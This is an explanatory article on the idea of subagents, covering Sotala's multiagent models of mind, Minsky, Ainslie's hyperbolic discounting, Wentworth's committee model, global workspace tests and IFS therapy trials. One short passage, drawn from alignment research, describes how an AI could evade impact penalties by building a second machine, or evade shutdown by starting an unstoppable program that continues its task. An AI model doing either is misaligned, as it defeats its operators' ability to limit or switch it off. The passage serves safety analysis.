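# Subagents: Kaj Sotala's Multiagent Models of Mind and Committee Models of Incomplete Preferences

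## What "subagent" means and where the idea came from

A subagent is a component of a larger system, and people ascribe goals to the component as well as to the system. Two sets of writings made the word common on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. In January 2019 Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer and researcher, began a sequence of posts that treats a person's mind as many processes with differing goals. That August John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the ends people intend), used a committee of subagents to represent an agent whose preferences leave some options unranked. The idea is much older, and accounts of it usually start with an ordinary failure of will.

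The early LessWrong post *Akrasia as a collective action problem* uses a stock example of what philosophers call akrasia, failing to do what one judges best. Maud sets her alarm for six before going to bed, but when it rings she hits snooze repeatedly. This is puzzling if Maud is a single agent with one settled set of wants, because she learned nothing overnight that counts against getting up early. The post instead treats her as two agents: BedtimeMaud, who likes to get up early, and MorningMaud, who has to do it and doesn't like to. Each acts sensibly given her own preferences, so the apparent inconsistency within one agent becomes a conflict of interest between two.

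### What counts as an agent

One commenter on that post objected that the brain contains nothing as robust as a miniature person you could negotiate with. The commenter agreed that groups of neurons compete, for instance over which orientation to see in an ambiguous drawing of a cube, but argued that we shouldn't credit them with a person's abilities.

Sotala avoids the difficulty by using a minimal definition of an agent. He takes it from a blog post, *Subagents Are Not A Metaphor*, which requires an agent to have values, a model of the world, and a search process that picks actions to serve those values. A thermostat qualifies because its value is the temperature set on the dial, its model of the world is the reading on its sensor, and its search chooses between turning the heater on and turning it off.

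Other definitions are looser or stricter than this one. David Poole and Alan Mackworth, in a textbook passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, count anything that acts in an environment as an agent, including worms, thermostats, companies and countries. The research overview *Agent* also requires a boundary between the agent and its surroundings, with channels for input and output, and its definition is meant to identify things that act on purpose. Whether a thermostat qualifies under this stricter definition depends on how strictly one interprets the word "search", since a thermostat compares two numbers without working out what would happen if it left the heater off.

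The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the intentional stance, in which an observer assumes that a thing has certain beliefs and desires, works out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and predicts that the thing will do it. People treat chess programs this way. They assume that a program wants to win, and so predict that it will capture an undefended queen, without tracing the state of its circuits. On Dennett's view, as *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises it, whether a system is an agent depends only on how useful it is for some observer to treat it as one. The post extends this to the mind itself, explaining the beliefs and desires that people find in themselves as the result of parts of the mind taking the intentional stance towards other parts, or towards the whole.

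The stance adds almost nothing for a thermostat, since anyone who knows the wiring can predict the device equally well without it. It adds more for MorningMaud, because nobody knows in that kind of detail how she works. But under both Sotala's definition and Dennett's stance, a process can count as a subagent without being able to plan ahead, deceive or keep a bargain, so anyone who ascribes those abilities to a part of Maud needs further evidence for them.

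The same reasoning applies to the whole person. In *Sequence introduction*, the first post in his series, Sotala calls the idea that a human is one goal-directed agent a "leaky abstraction". Programmers use this term for a simplification that hides a system's details and works well until those details matter. If we treat Maud as one agent, we can predict that she will go to work, eat lunch and avoid traffic. But this simplification fails at six in the morning, when we need a description with more parts.

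### Utility functions and missing preferences

Economists and decision theorists usually describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. BedtimeMaud might assign 10 to rising at six and 4 to rising at eight, while MorningMaud reverses the two. Each has a utility function, but no single fixed assignment of numbers to those outcomes fits both setting the alarm and snoozing it.

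Maud's problem is that her preference changes. An agent can also lack a preference between two options, which is easy to confuse with being indifferent. Suppose someone who cares at least slightly about money has two job offers, one as a nurse in her home town and one as a translator abroad. If she is indifferent, she rates the jobs exactly equal, so a $1 bonus on the nursing job should make her prefer it. But many people in her position would still have no preference after the bonus. Their preferences are incomplete, which means that for some pair of options they neither prefer one nor are indifferent.

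No utility function can describe the person who shrugs, because it would assign comparable numbers to options she can't compare. Call the two jobs A and B, and call the first job with its bonus A+. She prefers A+ to A, so A+ must have the higher number. She has no preference between A and B, so their numbers must be equal. A+ must then have a higher number than B, which would mean she prefers A+ to B, but she doesn't.

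The dollar test can only rule out indifference. If she values a dollar and the bonus doesn't sway her, she was not indifferent. If it does sway her, she may have been indifferent, or the dollar may have settled a comparison she could not otherwise make. Her choice doesn't reveal much either, since she has to accept one of the jobs or neither, whatever her preferences. Wentworth proposes representing such a person as a committee whose members each have a veto. One member might care about closeness to family and another about travel.

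### Minsky's society and Ainslie's successive selves

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave the best-known mechanical account of a divided mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He developed this account from his work with Seymour Papert on a robot that could build towers of blocks. Singh (2003) recounts in *Examining the Society of Mind* that no single method was enough even for this task. Vision alone could rarely determine an object's shape, so the robot also needed knowledge of which objects it was likely to meet. The working system required hundreds of small programs for jobs such as moving, seeing and grasping, and Minsky concluded that minds work in the same way. He called the small processes "agents", each simple enough to understand by itself, and used "agency" for a group of agents viewed in terms of what they accomplish together.

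Minsky's most useful contribution to the later discussion is his account of how agencies influence one another. He describes trying to concentrate on a problem while growing bored and sleepy. He then imagined that a competitor, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it first, and an angry wish to frustrate Challenger kept him working for a while. (The rival was real, but Minsky's *Glossary and Bibliography* explains that the name comes from Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Lost World*.) The real rival had never been interested in that sort of problem. In Minsky's terms, the agency Work used Anger to hold off Sleep, and it needed a fantasy to do this because it couldn't turn Anger on directly. In the section *Emotion* he compares this with using a stick to reach for something.

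Minsky argues that agents influence each other indirectly because "directness is too dangerous", in a passage that Sotala (2019) reprints at length in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*. If Work could switch off Sleep, people would wear out their bodies. If it could switch on Anger at will, they would fight all the time. A species whose members could turn off hunger or pain would soon die out. Evolution must therefore have removed the direct connections, so people have to influence themselves much as they influence others, with bribes, threats and stories, which often fail.

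The evidence for this is thin, consisting of one recollection and a conjecture about natural selection. But the idea does explain why deciding to be alert, calm, or hungry generally has no effect, while imagining the right scene sometimes does. A single-agent picture leaves this difference unclear.

Minsky's agencies coexist. George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist, divided the person across time instead. In *Picoeconomics* (1992) he treated a person as a succession of selves, each in charge for a moment and each with some stake in what the later ones do. The selves disagree because of the way people, and other animals, discount delayed rewards. A standard economic model shrinks the value of a reward by the same percentage for every extra hour of waiting. Under that rule, if one reward looks better than another today, it goes on looking better as both draw near. Ainslie argued from experiments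 that the real curve is closer to a hyperbola, on which a reward of size A after a delay D has the present value

V = A / (1 + kD),

where k measures impatience. This curve rises very steeply just before the reward arrives, and the steepness can reverse a preference.

Maud's morning shows how this happens. Suppose k is 1 per hour, more sleep at six is worth 50 to her, and an unhurried morning, which she enjoys at nine, is worth 180. At ten in the evening, the sleep is eight hours away and the unhurried morning eleven, so their present values are 50/9, or about 5.6, and 180/12, or 15. She sets the alarm. At six, the sleep is available at once and has its full value of 50, while the unhurried morning is still three hours away and worth 180/4, or 45, so she hits snooze. With these figures, her preference flips about nine minutes before the alarm rings, though she has learned nothing new and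 neither reward has changed.

Ainslie's account of willpower follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose Maud comes to see this morning's choice as a precedent, so that if she sleeps in today, she expects to do so on the next two mornings as well. At six o'clock, three mornings of extra sleep are worth 50 + 2 + 1, or 53, while three good mornings are worth 45 + 6.4 + 3.5, or almost 55, so she gets up. Ainslie called such self-imposed precedents personal rules. He compared the relation between successive selves to a repeated bargaining game, in which each self cooperates only while it expects the later ones to do the same. Such a bargain is fragile, because if Maud can persuade herself that today is an exception (she has a cold, for example), today's choice no longer counts as a precedent, and she is back to comparing 50 with 45.

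A self in Ainslie's sense need not be sophisticated. In an experiment he published in 1974, ten pigeons could peck a key for a little food immediately or refrain and get more food later. Most pecked nearly every time. He then added a second key, available earlier, that the pigeons could peck to remove the temptation before it arose. Three of the ten learned to peck it consistently. These pigeons restricted their own later choices, and their behavior can be explained without assuming that they thought of themselves as several selves.

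### The idea on LessWrong before 2019

Writers on LessWrong took up both ways of dividing a person, often without distinguishing them. The site's tag page *Subagents* lists posts going back to 2008. In December 2009, Wei Dai proposed a model of an unconscious master and a conscious slave, each with its own values, in which the master can change what the slave wants. In August 2010, Scott Alexander extended the model to conflicts between the two. Alicorn had meanwhile recommended pretending to be several agents as a practical exercise. She argued in *City of Lights* (2010) that it helps people notice complications in themselves that they would otherwise miss, a claim that does not depend on whether the agents exist.

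*Akrasia as a collective action problem* brought in welfare economics. If Maud rises at six, MorningMaud bears the whole burden, while the benefit goes to the Mauds of the rest of the day. If she sleeps in, she enjoys the whole benefit and the others suffer for it, just as a factory's neighbours suffer from its smoke. The post considers remedies that governments and markets use against pollution. Maud can legislate by sheer willpower, which takes a lot of effort and is unreliable. She can negotiate by promising MorningMaud a hot shower or one late morning a week. Or she can deputize a friend to hold her to her word. The post reports finding no equivalent of a tax on the harm. The analogy is also strained because the nice breakfast that rewards MorningMaud comes at the expense of MoneyMaud, who stands for one of Maud's concerns rather than a time of day. And because the Mauds of different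 hours never exist at the same time, the Maud of nine o'clock can offer nothing at six except through a rule or habit that Maud already has.

Some of this writing did not favour subagents. Alexander's 2011 posts about a "blue-minimizing robot" describe a machine that fires a laser at anything blue. An onlooker would say its goal is to rid the world of blue, but it keeps firing at a blue hologram that no laser can destroy, because it is following a program and has no such goal. Sotala cites these posts as forerunners. They support his complaint about treating a person as a single agent, but they apply equally to the parts, since a process in Maud's brain could also look purposeful without having the purpose it seems to have.

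In 2011, Sotala wrote about the psychologist Robert Kurzban's view that the mind consists of modules, which can hold contradictory beliefs without anything detecting the contradiction. In December 2018, a month before Sotala's sequence began, Jan Kulveit argued that if a person's wants come from several conflicting parts, an AI built to learn what that person wants has no single target to learn.

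### Mind, committee and created system

"Subagent" now has at least three meanings, including Sotala's and Wentworth's. Sotala, like Minsky, uses it for a process in a mind, and whether a given brain contains such a process is a question for psychology and neuroscience. Wentworth uses it for a member of a mathematical committee. The committee represents a person's preferences correctly if it accepts and refuses the same offers as she does, even if nothing in her head corresponds to its members. A proof about committees therefore establishes nothing about brains and could not be refuted by a brain scan.

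In the remaining use, a subagent is a separate system that an AI builds or dispatches. Coding agents are language models that write and run software, and makers of coding tools use the word for the workers to which these agents hand off parts of a large task. Willison explains in *Subagents* that this saves room in the main model's limited working memory. Nouri (2026) says in *The minimal case for a minimal subagents implementation in Pi* that subagent add-ons are among the most popular for one such tool.

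Before these products existed, alignment researchers worried about the systems an agent might create. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant imagine an agent, Emmy, who is part of the world she reasons about. While looking for good plans, she may start other optimizers, on purpose or by accident, which can cause trouble if they grow powerful and do not share her goals.

An AI can also get around two proposed safeguards by creating other systems. An impact measure penalizes an AI for changing the world too much or gaining too much power over it. If the penalty tracks only what the AI itself does or could do, the AI can avoid it by building a second machine to do the work while staying weak itself. Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction and shutdown. An AI might let its operators switch it off at any time but have already started another program, with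 no off switch, that continues the task. The AI doesn't have to be malicious to do either of these things, only to pursue its goal by whatever route the rule leaves open. Banning all delegation would close the gap, but it would also forbid things like sending a person on an errand. A narrower rule would have to specify which of the things an AI sets in motion count as its own actions.

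## Sotala's model: how parts compete for consciousness and action

Sotala's criticism of the single-agent view was partly directed at LessWrong. The site's founding essays, known as the Sequences, explained many failures of rationality as cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgment. In *Sequence introduction* he calls this their biggest flaw. Anyone who assumes that a person is one agent pursuing goals will naturally look for irrationality in that agent's reasoning, but Sotala thinks that learning about biases has not made people much more effective. He wanted a more detailed account of the mind to work from.

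The index of *Multiagent Models of Mind* lists 22 posts, and the early ones build on each other. Sotala starts with a theory of consciousness from neuroscience because it describes how separate brain systems exchange information. He then designs an imaginary robot based on that theory, and its components resemble the "parts" of Internal Family Systems (IFS), a psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz developed. He uses the same components to explain akrasia and to ask how disagreeing subagents might be reconciled. Later posts extend the model to trauma, deliberate reasoning and meditation. Throughout the series, "subagent" means a process in a brain or in the robot that represents one.

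### The global workspace

Sotala takes global workspace theory from *Consciousness and the Brain* (2014) by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised systems that work at the same time, mostly outside awareness. A network of neurons, called the global workspace, connects these systems and can hold one item at a time. Once an item enters the workspace, the network broadcasts it and many systems start working on it together. If you notice a smell of smoke, for example, you can try to remember whether you left the stove on, ask someone about it, or get up and look. The contents of the workspace are roughly what a person is conscious of.

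In Sotala's model, subagents communicate through the workspace. They have no direct access to each other and can respond only to what reaches the workspace. In *Subagents, introspective awareness, and blending*, he connects this with a meditation manual, *The Mind Illuminated*, which describes consciousness as a series of separate moments, each containing a single mental object.

The Cogitate Consortium has since run a large test of the theory, reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). The consortium brought Dehaene together with supporters of integrated information theory, a rival theory that places consciousness mainly in the back of the cortex. The two sides agreed in advance which results would count against their theories, and neutral researchers collected and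 analysed the data.

The consortium tested 256 people, of whom 120 lay in MRI scanners and 102 had the magnetic fields of their brains recorded. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone watched a sequence of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and looked out for a few targets. The pictures were easy to see, so a faint image could not explain a missing signal.

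Dehaene's version of the theory gives the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, a central role in broadcasting, and it predicted that activity there would reveal what a person was seeing. This was partly right. Using the prefrontal electrodes, a computer program could tell faces from objects about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, whether or not the difference mattered to the viewer's task. But it could not tell which particular face or object a person was looking at, or which way a face was turned. With electrodes further back, it could tell which way a face was turned about 95% of the time.

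The theory also predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, since both events change what the viewer is conscious of. Many electrodes recorded the first burst, but in the main analysis none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded both. The same analysis found the double burst at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. A third prediction, of brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and areas that respond to faces or objects, failed on the measure the two sides had agreed on, though an exploratory measure gave it some support.

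A central prediction of integrated information theory also failed, because the researchers did not find the lasting synchrony that the theory requires at the back of the brain. The consortium declined to name a winner. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test both theories in non-human primates and mice.

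Ferrante and colleagues point out that they tested where in the brain each theory locates consciousness, and that a theorist could change the location and keep the computational core. The robot needs only that core, a shared space that holds one thing at a time and broadcasts it. The results challenge the claim that the workspace roughly matches consciousness more, because viewers saw which way the faces were turned, yet this detail was largely missing from the region that was supposed to broadcast it. If the brain broadcasts only some of what a person experiences, then being vividly aware of a memory does not guarantee that other brain systems can use all of it. Sotala relies on something like that guarantee when he explains why talking about painful memories helps.

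Competition between subagents, which matters most to Sotala's account of behavior, was not tested. Each picture appeared alone with the viewer's full attention on it, so nothing competed with it.

### A robot that learns to be afraid

In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019), Sotala uses the example of a robot to make IFS plausible to readers who might dismiss it as nonsense, as he had at first. He begins with the problem that a robot that learns by trial and error will sooner or later damage itself. If it narrowly escapes an accident, it may forget what happened and try the same thing again.

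He handles the forgetting with an idea borrowed from a 2016 paper by Lipton and colleagues. The robot keeps a permanent store of danger states, which are situations that came just before a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is a burn, holding a finger just above the hot stove is a danger state. The robot uses this store to train a fear model, which estimates how likely a new situation is to end badly. A good fear model also works for stoves in other kitchens but doesn't make the robot run away from every stove it sees.

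Lipton's method needs someone to label catastrophes beforehand. Sotala instead gives the robot sensors for damage and low battery. When the distress from these sensors passes a threshold, the robot drops everything else, tries to escape, and saves a memory of the situation and what led up to it. It later replays the memory in its workspace to train the fear model. Sotala compares this to the Little Albert experiment, in which a researcher made a frightening noise each time a baby saw a laboratory rat. Albert became afraid of the rat, and then of furry things in general.

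A fear model warns the robot when danger is already close. This may be enough for stoves, which don't move, but not for enemies who go looking for the robot, such as the people Sotala imagines protesting against robots taking their jobs. He therefore pairs each fear model with a manager, a subagent that learns which actions would eventually set off the fear model and blocks them. The fear model might react to the protesters' signs, while the manager keeps the robot away from their headquarters. Sotala adapted the manager from a 2017 system by Saunders and colleagues, in which a program learns to predict and block actions a human overseer would forbid.

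If the fear model activates anyway, a third kind of subagent, the firefighter, tries to get the robot out of the situation quickly. A default planner also proposes whatever it expects to bring the most reward, but it has little influence. A self-narrator turns the robot's actions into a story about one agent, such as "I, Robby the Robot, made breakfast by cooking eggs and bacon". The narrator has access to the robot's intentions and actions but not to the subagents behind them, so it would describe a single self even in a robot with many conflicting subagents.

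The subagents influence the robot by submitting objects to the workspace. An object can be an emotion, such as fear, or an intention, such as making breakfast. Subagents that submit the same object are voting for it. At each time step the robot picks one of the submitted objects at random, with a probability proportional to its votes. A fear model has more votes when something activates it more strongly. If an intention stays in the workspace for several steps, the robot's motor system carries it out. A subagent with no power to forbid an action can therefore still prevent it by getting something else into the workspace in time.

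### How an alliance forms

Sotala argues that subagents can form alliances under this rule without access to each other. Suppose the robot is standing near the stove. A curious subagent proposes poking it to see whether it still burns, the default planner proposes cooking dinner, and a manager has learned to prevent burns. Sotala expects the manager to learn to vote for cooking dinner.

He gives no vote counts, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Let dinner have 3 votes and the stove 3, let the manager have 2 votes to place, and let an option win once it has filled the workspace for three steps in a row. If an option has a share p of the votes, the average number of steps it needs to get three in a row is

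1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³.

An option's chance of getting there first is proportional to 1 divided by this number.

If the manager votes for daydreaming, dinner and the stove each have 3/8 of the votes and would need about 29 steps on average, while daydreaming has 1/4 and would need about 84. The robot then pokes the stove about 43% of the time, cooks dinner equally often, and daydreams about 15% of the time. If the manager votes for dinner instead, dinner has 5/8 of the votes and needs about 8 steps, and the robot pokes the stove about 22% of the time.

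The manager has roughly halved the risk. The stove still has 3/8 of the votes and is as likely as before to enter the workspace at each step, but dinner usually enters three times in a row before the stove does. Voting for dinner works better than voting for daydreaming because an intention has to persist before the robot acts on it. Sotala explains the alliance slightly differently, saying that a vote for dinner makes the curious subagent's intention less likely to reach consciousness, but under his rule a vote for daydreaming reduces that likelihood by the same amount.

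The manager can learn this by trial and error. The idea of dinner is already in the workspace, and when the manager votes for it, the fear model goes off less often. The manager needs no information about the planner and has no goal involving dinner, so on another day it might support a different distraction. This makes some managers hard to detect. If a manager keeps steering the robot away from a task, the robot may just seem to lose interest or forget, and the self-narrator, lacking a better explanation, will record that Robby is forgetful.

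The design can also go wrong because managers and firefighters learn to quiet the fear model, whether or not this keeps the robot safe. Thinking about the protesters' headquarters might set off the fear model, and if a manager learns to block such thoughts, the robot can no longer plan sensibly about the place. Firefighters can also cause compulsions. In one of Sotala's examples, a robot with a fear of stoves starts making breakfast, flees, and distracts itself with pictures of naked robots. It then becomes afraid of never getting breakfast made, and a second firefighter quiets this new fear by pushing the same pictures even harder. Once the fear of the stove has faded, the first firefighter switches off and stops voting for the pictures. The fear about breakfast is then no longer suppressed, and the robot rushes back to the stove.

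### Exiles, protectors and the Self

IFS describes similar parts. An exile holds the memory of something painful that the person could not cope with at the time, such as a romantic rejection. Managers keep the exile out of awareness, perhaps by stopping the person from asking anyone out. Firefighters act once the pain has begun, for example by getting the person to drink after another rejection. Some writers call both managers and firefighters protectors. The robot's managers and firefighters correspond to the IFS parts with the same names, and its stored memory and the fear model trained on it correspond to the exile.

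In Sotala's model, exiles exist because the brain stores memories of frightening events separately so that they won't be lost. Schwartz's explanation is that parts split off to protect the rest of the mind from damage. This had made no evolutionary sense to Sotala, who saw no reason for a mind to evolve to break apart after a frightening event, which gives the brain information but doesn't injure it. In his model, a person who had a bad childhood isn't damaged in Schwartz's sense, but their brain classes a long list of situations as unsafe.

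Sotala found the Self the hardest element of IFS to accept. Schwartz holds that everyone has a calm, curious and compassionate Self underneath their parts, but nothing in the robot corresponds to it. Sotala identifies the Self with a state of the whole system in which no subagent has a disproportionate share of the votes. Fear models and protectors work like emergency overrides, and when none of them is active, he thinks, the mind returns to being calm and open. He supports this with a 1998 proposal by the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson that positive emotions lead people to play, explore and enjoy company, which builds skills and friendships for later. An animal is free to do these things when nothing is threatening it. IFS therapists also speak of "Self-leadership", which Sotala thinks requires only that protectors take over less often, not that there be an inner leader.

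Sotala already knew IFS when he chose the robot's components, so the match between the robot and the therapy is weaker evidence than it may seem. He presents the robot as an argument that something like IFS could be true, and the argument succeeds because each component does a job an engineer might want done and none needs to be anything like a small person.

### Why people don't do what they think best

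Sotala turns from the robot to human behavior in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*. He calls an agent coherent if it switches to a better strategy when it becomes aware of one. People often do this easily. If you tell someone that doing their chores in another order would save time, they will probably switch. Sotala therefore needs to explain why Maud keeps hitting snooze even though she knows she'd be better off getting up.

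Sotala bases the neural part of his account on a model by Redgrave and others of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Different brain systems send the basal ganglia bids for or against an action, and a strong bid inhibits the competing systems until one action dominates. Sotala illustrates this with a diner at a restaurant in Jurassic Park. While the meal is going well, the hunger system's bids inhibit the threat system. When two velociraptors come in through the window, the threat system's much stronger bids override the hunger system's, and the diner runs.

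The robot draws lots, so an option with few votes sometimes wins. In the basal ganglia model, the leading option suppresses the others, which makes such wins less likely. In both models, a person's considered judgment is one input among several, which is what matters most for akrasia.

Sotala suggests that a bid reflects a system's estimate of how likely an action is to be best, and that the brain gives more weight to bids from systems that deal with important things, such as survival. Combining the estimate and the weight amounts to a rough calculation of expected utility. Protectors' bids get a great deal of weight because protectors deal with outcomes that the brain has classed as catastrophic.

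A habit can win without any protector. Sotala describes checking his phone whenever he is bored, even though he thinks he had more ideas when he let his mind wander. Checking the phone has been rewarding many times and occasionally turns up something valuable, while the benefits of a wandering mind are harder to confirm. He cites a 2010 review by Redgrave and colleagues that distinguishes slow, goal-directed control, in which expected results determine the action, from fast, habitual control, in which a cue triggers a learned response. Long practice and stress both favour habit. Chronically stressed rats, for instance, become insensitive to changes in an outcome's value.

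Sotala concludes that people who fail to change a habit don't know, as whole systems, that the change would be good, because only some of their subsystems are convinced. He sums this up as "Akrasia is subagent disagreement about what to do." In Maud's case, staying in bed has been pleasant every time, while the rewards of an early start come later, if at all. Under Ainslie's discount curve, she has a reason to snooze even when she is certain of the later reward. But Sotala thinks delay matters because it leaves room for doubt, so a run of early starts that clearly went better should make it easier for her to get up.

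Protectors cause more persistent problems, because a new one can form to deal with the side effects of an old one. Sotala's example is a man he calls Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. One protector makes Eric say yes to every request. As an adult he takes on far too much, but refusing still feels dangerous, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask him for things. Some people still reach him, and a third protector then makes him exhausted and depressed. This gives him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised, and people eventually stop asking him for anything important.

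Learning to say no would be simpler than any of this. Eric's default planner might work that out eventually, but it has no direct access to what the first protector is guarding against, and that protector can outvote it. New protectors therefore join the older ones instead of replacing them. Sotala thinks most people get by with layers of protectors like these. The arrangement fails when their circumstances change, or when stress is so constant that one protector keeps setting off the next and leaves no room for planning.

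Sotala names three conditions under which people can change a behavior. The mind as a whole must consider it likely enough that the new behavior is better. No heavily weighted subagent, such as a protector, must be blocking the change. And the person needs enough slack, meaning spare time and energy, to try something new and see the result. Eric fails the second condition, and someone working two jobs might fail the third.

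These conditions are useful as a checklist, but they risk being circular as an explanation. Sotala allows that a person who seems to be acting against their own interests may be coherent after all, because a protector they are unaware of is keeping them out of danger. If an observer's only evidence for that protector is the person's failure to change, citing the protector explains nothing. Some of the account's predictions don't depend on hidden protectors. For example, people should drop a habit quickly when the alternative is plainly and immediately better, and slowly when the alternative's benefits are remote. Sotala reports that his own habits change this way, but any theory in which people learn from rewards would predict much the same.

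## Resolving inner conflict, and whether the parts are real

Eric, the man in Sotala's example who cannot refuse a request, has three layers of protectors because he still expects disagreement to be dangerous. If he stopped expecting that, he would no longer need them. Sotala thinks lasting change usually happens this way, with a conflict between subagents (by which he means brain processes) ending when the information behind one of them changes. In his model, trying harder only adds another bid. His account of how the information changes comes from *Unlocking the Emotional Brain* (2012), by the psychotherapists Bruce Ecker, Robin Ticic and Laurel Hulley, which he reviewed later in 2019.

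### How an old belief changes

The book builds on memory reconsolidation, the process by which a recalled memory becomes open to change before the brain stores it again. Ecker and his co-authors use the word "schema" for a set of emotional beliefs about how the world works, which a person may never have put into words. The therapist first looks for the schema that makes a symptom seem necessary, and for something the client knows that contradicts it. The change itself takes three steps:

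1. The client recalls the old belief vividly enough for it to feel true.
2. While it still feels true, the client brings to mind an experience that contradicts it.
3. The client repeats the pairing a few times.

Richard, one of the clients in the book, constantly doubted himself at work. His therapist asked him to imagine making useful comments in a meeting and feeling confident about them. This made Richard uncomfortable, and he realised that he associated confidence with his father, whom he remembered as arrogant and insensitive. He believed that people would hate him if he ever sounded sure of himself, so doubting himself kept him safe. Later, he thought of a solution during a meeting but kept quiet. A colleague then confidently proposed the same solution, and nobody minded. The therapist had Richard imagine that scene again, feel that confidence would make people hate him, and then notice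 how the others had actually reacted to his colleague. They repeated this several times. When the therapist later asked about the old fear, Richard said it no longer troubled him and "it seems a little strange that it ever did".

In Sotala's terms, one system in Richard's brain held the expectation and others had the evidence against it, and the two had never been in the global workspace together. But the workspace holds only one item at a time, so it isn't obvious how anyone could hold two beliefs there at once. A reader who tried the exercise raised this problem after noticing a gap of at least half a second between one belief and the other. Sotala replied that alternating between them is probably enough if the person feels the discrepancy, as people do when they say "oh" after someone points out a mistake. If the person never feels it, they may be working on the wrong belief. Someone who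 seems convinced that they always fail may actually believe that successful people get hurt by jealous ones, and a list of past successes doesn't contradict that.

The method can also fail because the old belief is true, or because a second belief supports it. The LessWrong commenter pjeby, who uses similar methods with clients, gives the example of Joe, whose mother punished him for bragging. Joe stops believing that bragging leads to disaster and starts promoting his work. But he also learned from her that people who aren't punished for bragging become obnoxious, so he feels vaguely bad about it and soon stops.

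### Internal Double Crux, unblending and meditation

Sotala interprets several other practices as ways of bringing separated information together. Internal Double Crux is a technique from the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. A person with two conflicting urges lets each side state its case in turn, while the other side looks for what is true in it. The wiki page *Internal Double Crux* justifies this by comparing the urges to two people who make different predictions from the same information, at least one of whom must be wrong. It argues that if you want to get good at running and also never want to leave the couch, at least one of the models behind those desires is likewise wrong or incomplete.

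This works better for beliefs than for desires. Someone may avoid running because they expect the neighbours to laugh, and they can check whether the neighbours do. But someone who is right about everything that running involves may still want both fitness and rest, and then there is no error to find. The technique can also unfairly favour the more articulate side. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center, later guessed that it had often led people to overpower the less verbal parts of their minds with verbal reasoning, even when the reasoning was mistaken. She described a man, "Bob", who had burnt out doing AI safety work. After a session with her, he was happily unworried about going back to it, but about a year later he burnt out again.

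In IFS, a person is "blended" with a part when they experience everything it puts into consciousness as true. Someone fully blended with anger at a friend sees the friend as a horrible person. When partly blended, they suspect that the anger is unfair but snap at the friend anyway. When unblended, they recognise that a part of them thinks the friend is horrible, and the rest of the mind can treat this as one opinion. *Subagents, introspective awareness, and blending* compares the change to a robot that stops recording "it's raining" and starts recording "sensor 62 is reporting rain". Once the record includes the source, a system that knows how reliable sensor 62 is can contribute that information. An IFS therapist might get a similar effect by asking a client where in the body they feel the anger and what it would look like, which makes it easier to see the anger as a mental event.

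Sotala also has an explanation for why IFS often works without anyone searching for the right counterexample. He thinks every extreme reaction rests on a prediction that some outcome would be unbearable. If a person can stay calm while recalling the original memory, the calm contradicts that prediction, whether they fear being a bad person or being left alone. But the exercise could also work by simple exposure, since people who repeatedly face something frightening without harm tend to become less afraid of it.

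Unblending depends on noticing what the mind is doing, which meditation trains. A thought can pass through consciousness without leaving any record. When Sotala began checking during walks what he had just been thinking, he was surprised to find that he usually forgot roughly 95% of it. Much of it was useless rumination. Seeing how much time he spent on this frustrated him, and he began to ruminate less. In his model, a dedicated subagent produces summaries of recent mental activity, and practice makes it produce more of them. Other subagents can then respond to a conflict that used to pass unnoticed, in this case between ruminating and wanting to enjoy a walk.

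### What the trials and experiments show

IFS has few controlled trials. In a pilot published in 2017, Shelley Haddock and colleagues randomly assigned 37 college women with depression to IFS or to usual treatment, which was cognitive behavioral or interpersonal therapy. Symptoms fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. In 2021 Hilary Hodgdon and colleagues gave 16 sessions of IFS to 17 adults with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) who had suffered several kinds of trauma in childhood. A month after treatment, 92% of those they assessed no longer met the criteria for PTSD, but the study had no comparison group. In a small, non-randomized 2025 pilot of online IFS for people with both PTSD and addiction, scores on a PTSD questionnaire fell by about 1.7 points a week over 12 weeks, and 54% of participants improved enough to matter clinically.

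The most informative PTSD study so far is *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment* (Joss, Comeau and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 60 patients to a program based on IFS or to Nature-Based Stress Reduction for Trauma Survivors. Both programs had 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. Symptoms, rated by clinicians in a standard interview, fell significantly in both groups, with no significant difference between the two. The IFS patients attended more sessions and were more satisfied with their group.

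According to IFS Institute's *New Research Milestone*, the funding came from the Foundation for Self Leadership, the institute's non-profit partner, though the research team worked independently. The lack of a difference doesn't prove that the programs are equally good, because a trial with about 30 people in each group is likely to detect a gap only if it is fairly large, around 0.7 standard deviations or more. Since every patient received some treatment, the trial also can't show how much they would have improved without any.

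These studies suggest that people with depression or PTSD tend to improve during IFS, but they don't show that working with parts causes the improvement. Patients in the nature program improved too, and they had the same number of sessions with a group and a counselor. Even if IFS patients had clearly improved more, the difference could have been due to the compassion, the return to painful memories, or the patients' liking for the format. A better test would give two groups the same memory exercises and have only one of them address its parts. This would show whether talking to parts helps, but not whether parts exist, because the exercise could work for a different reason than its inventor believed.

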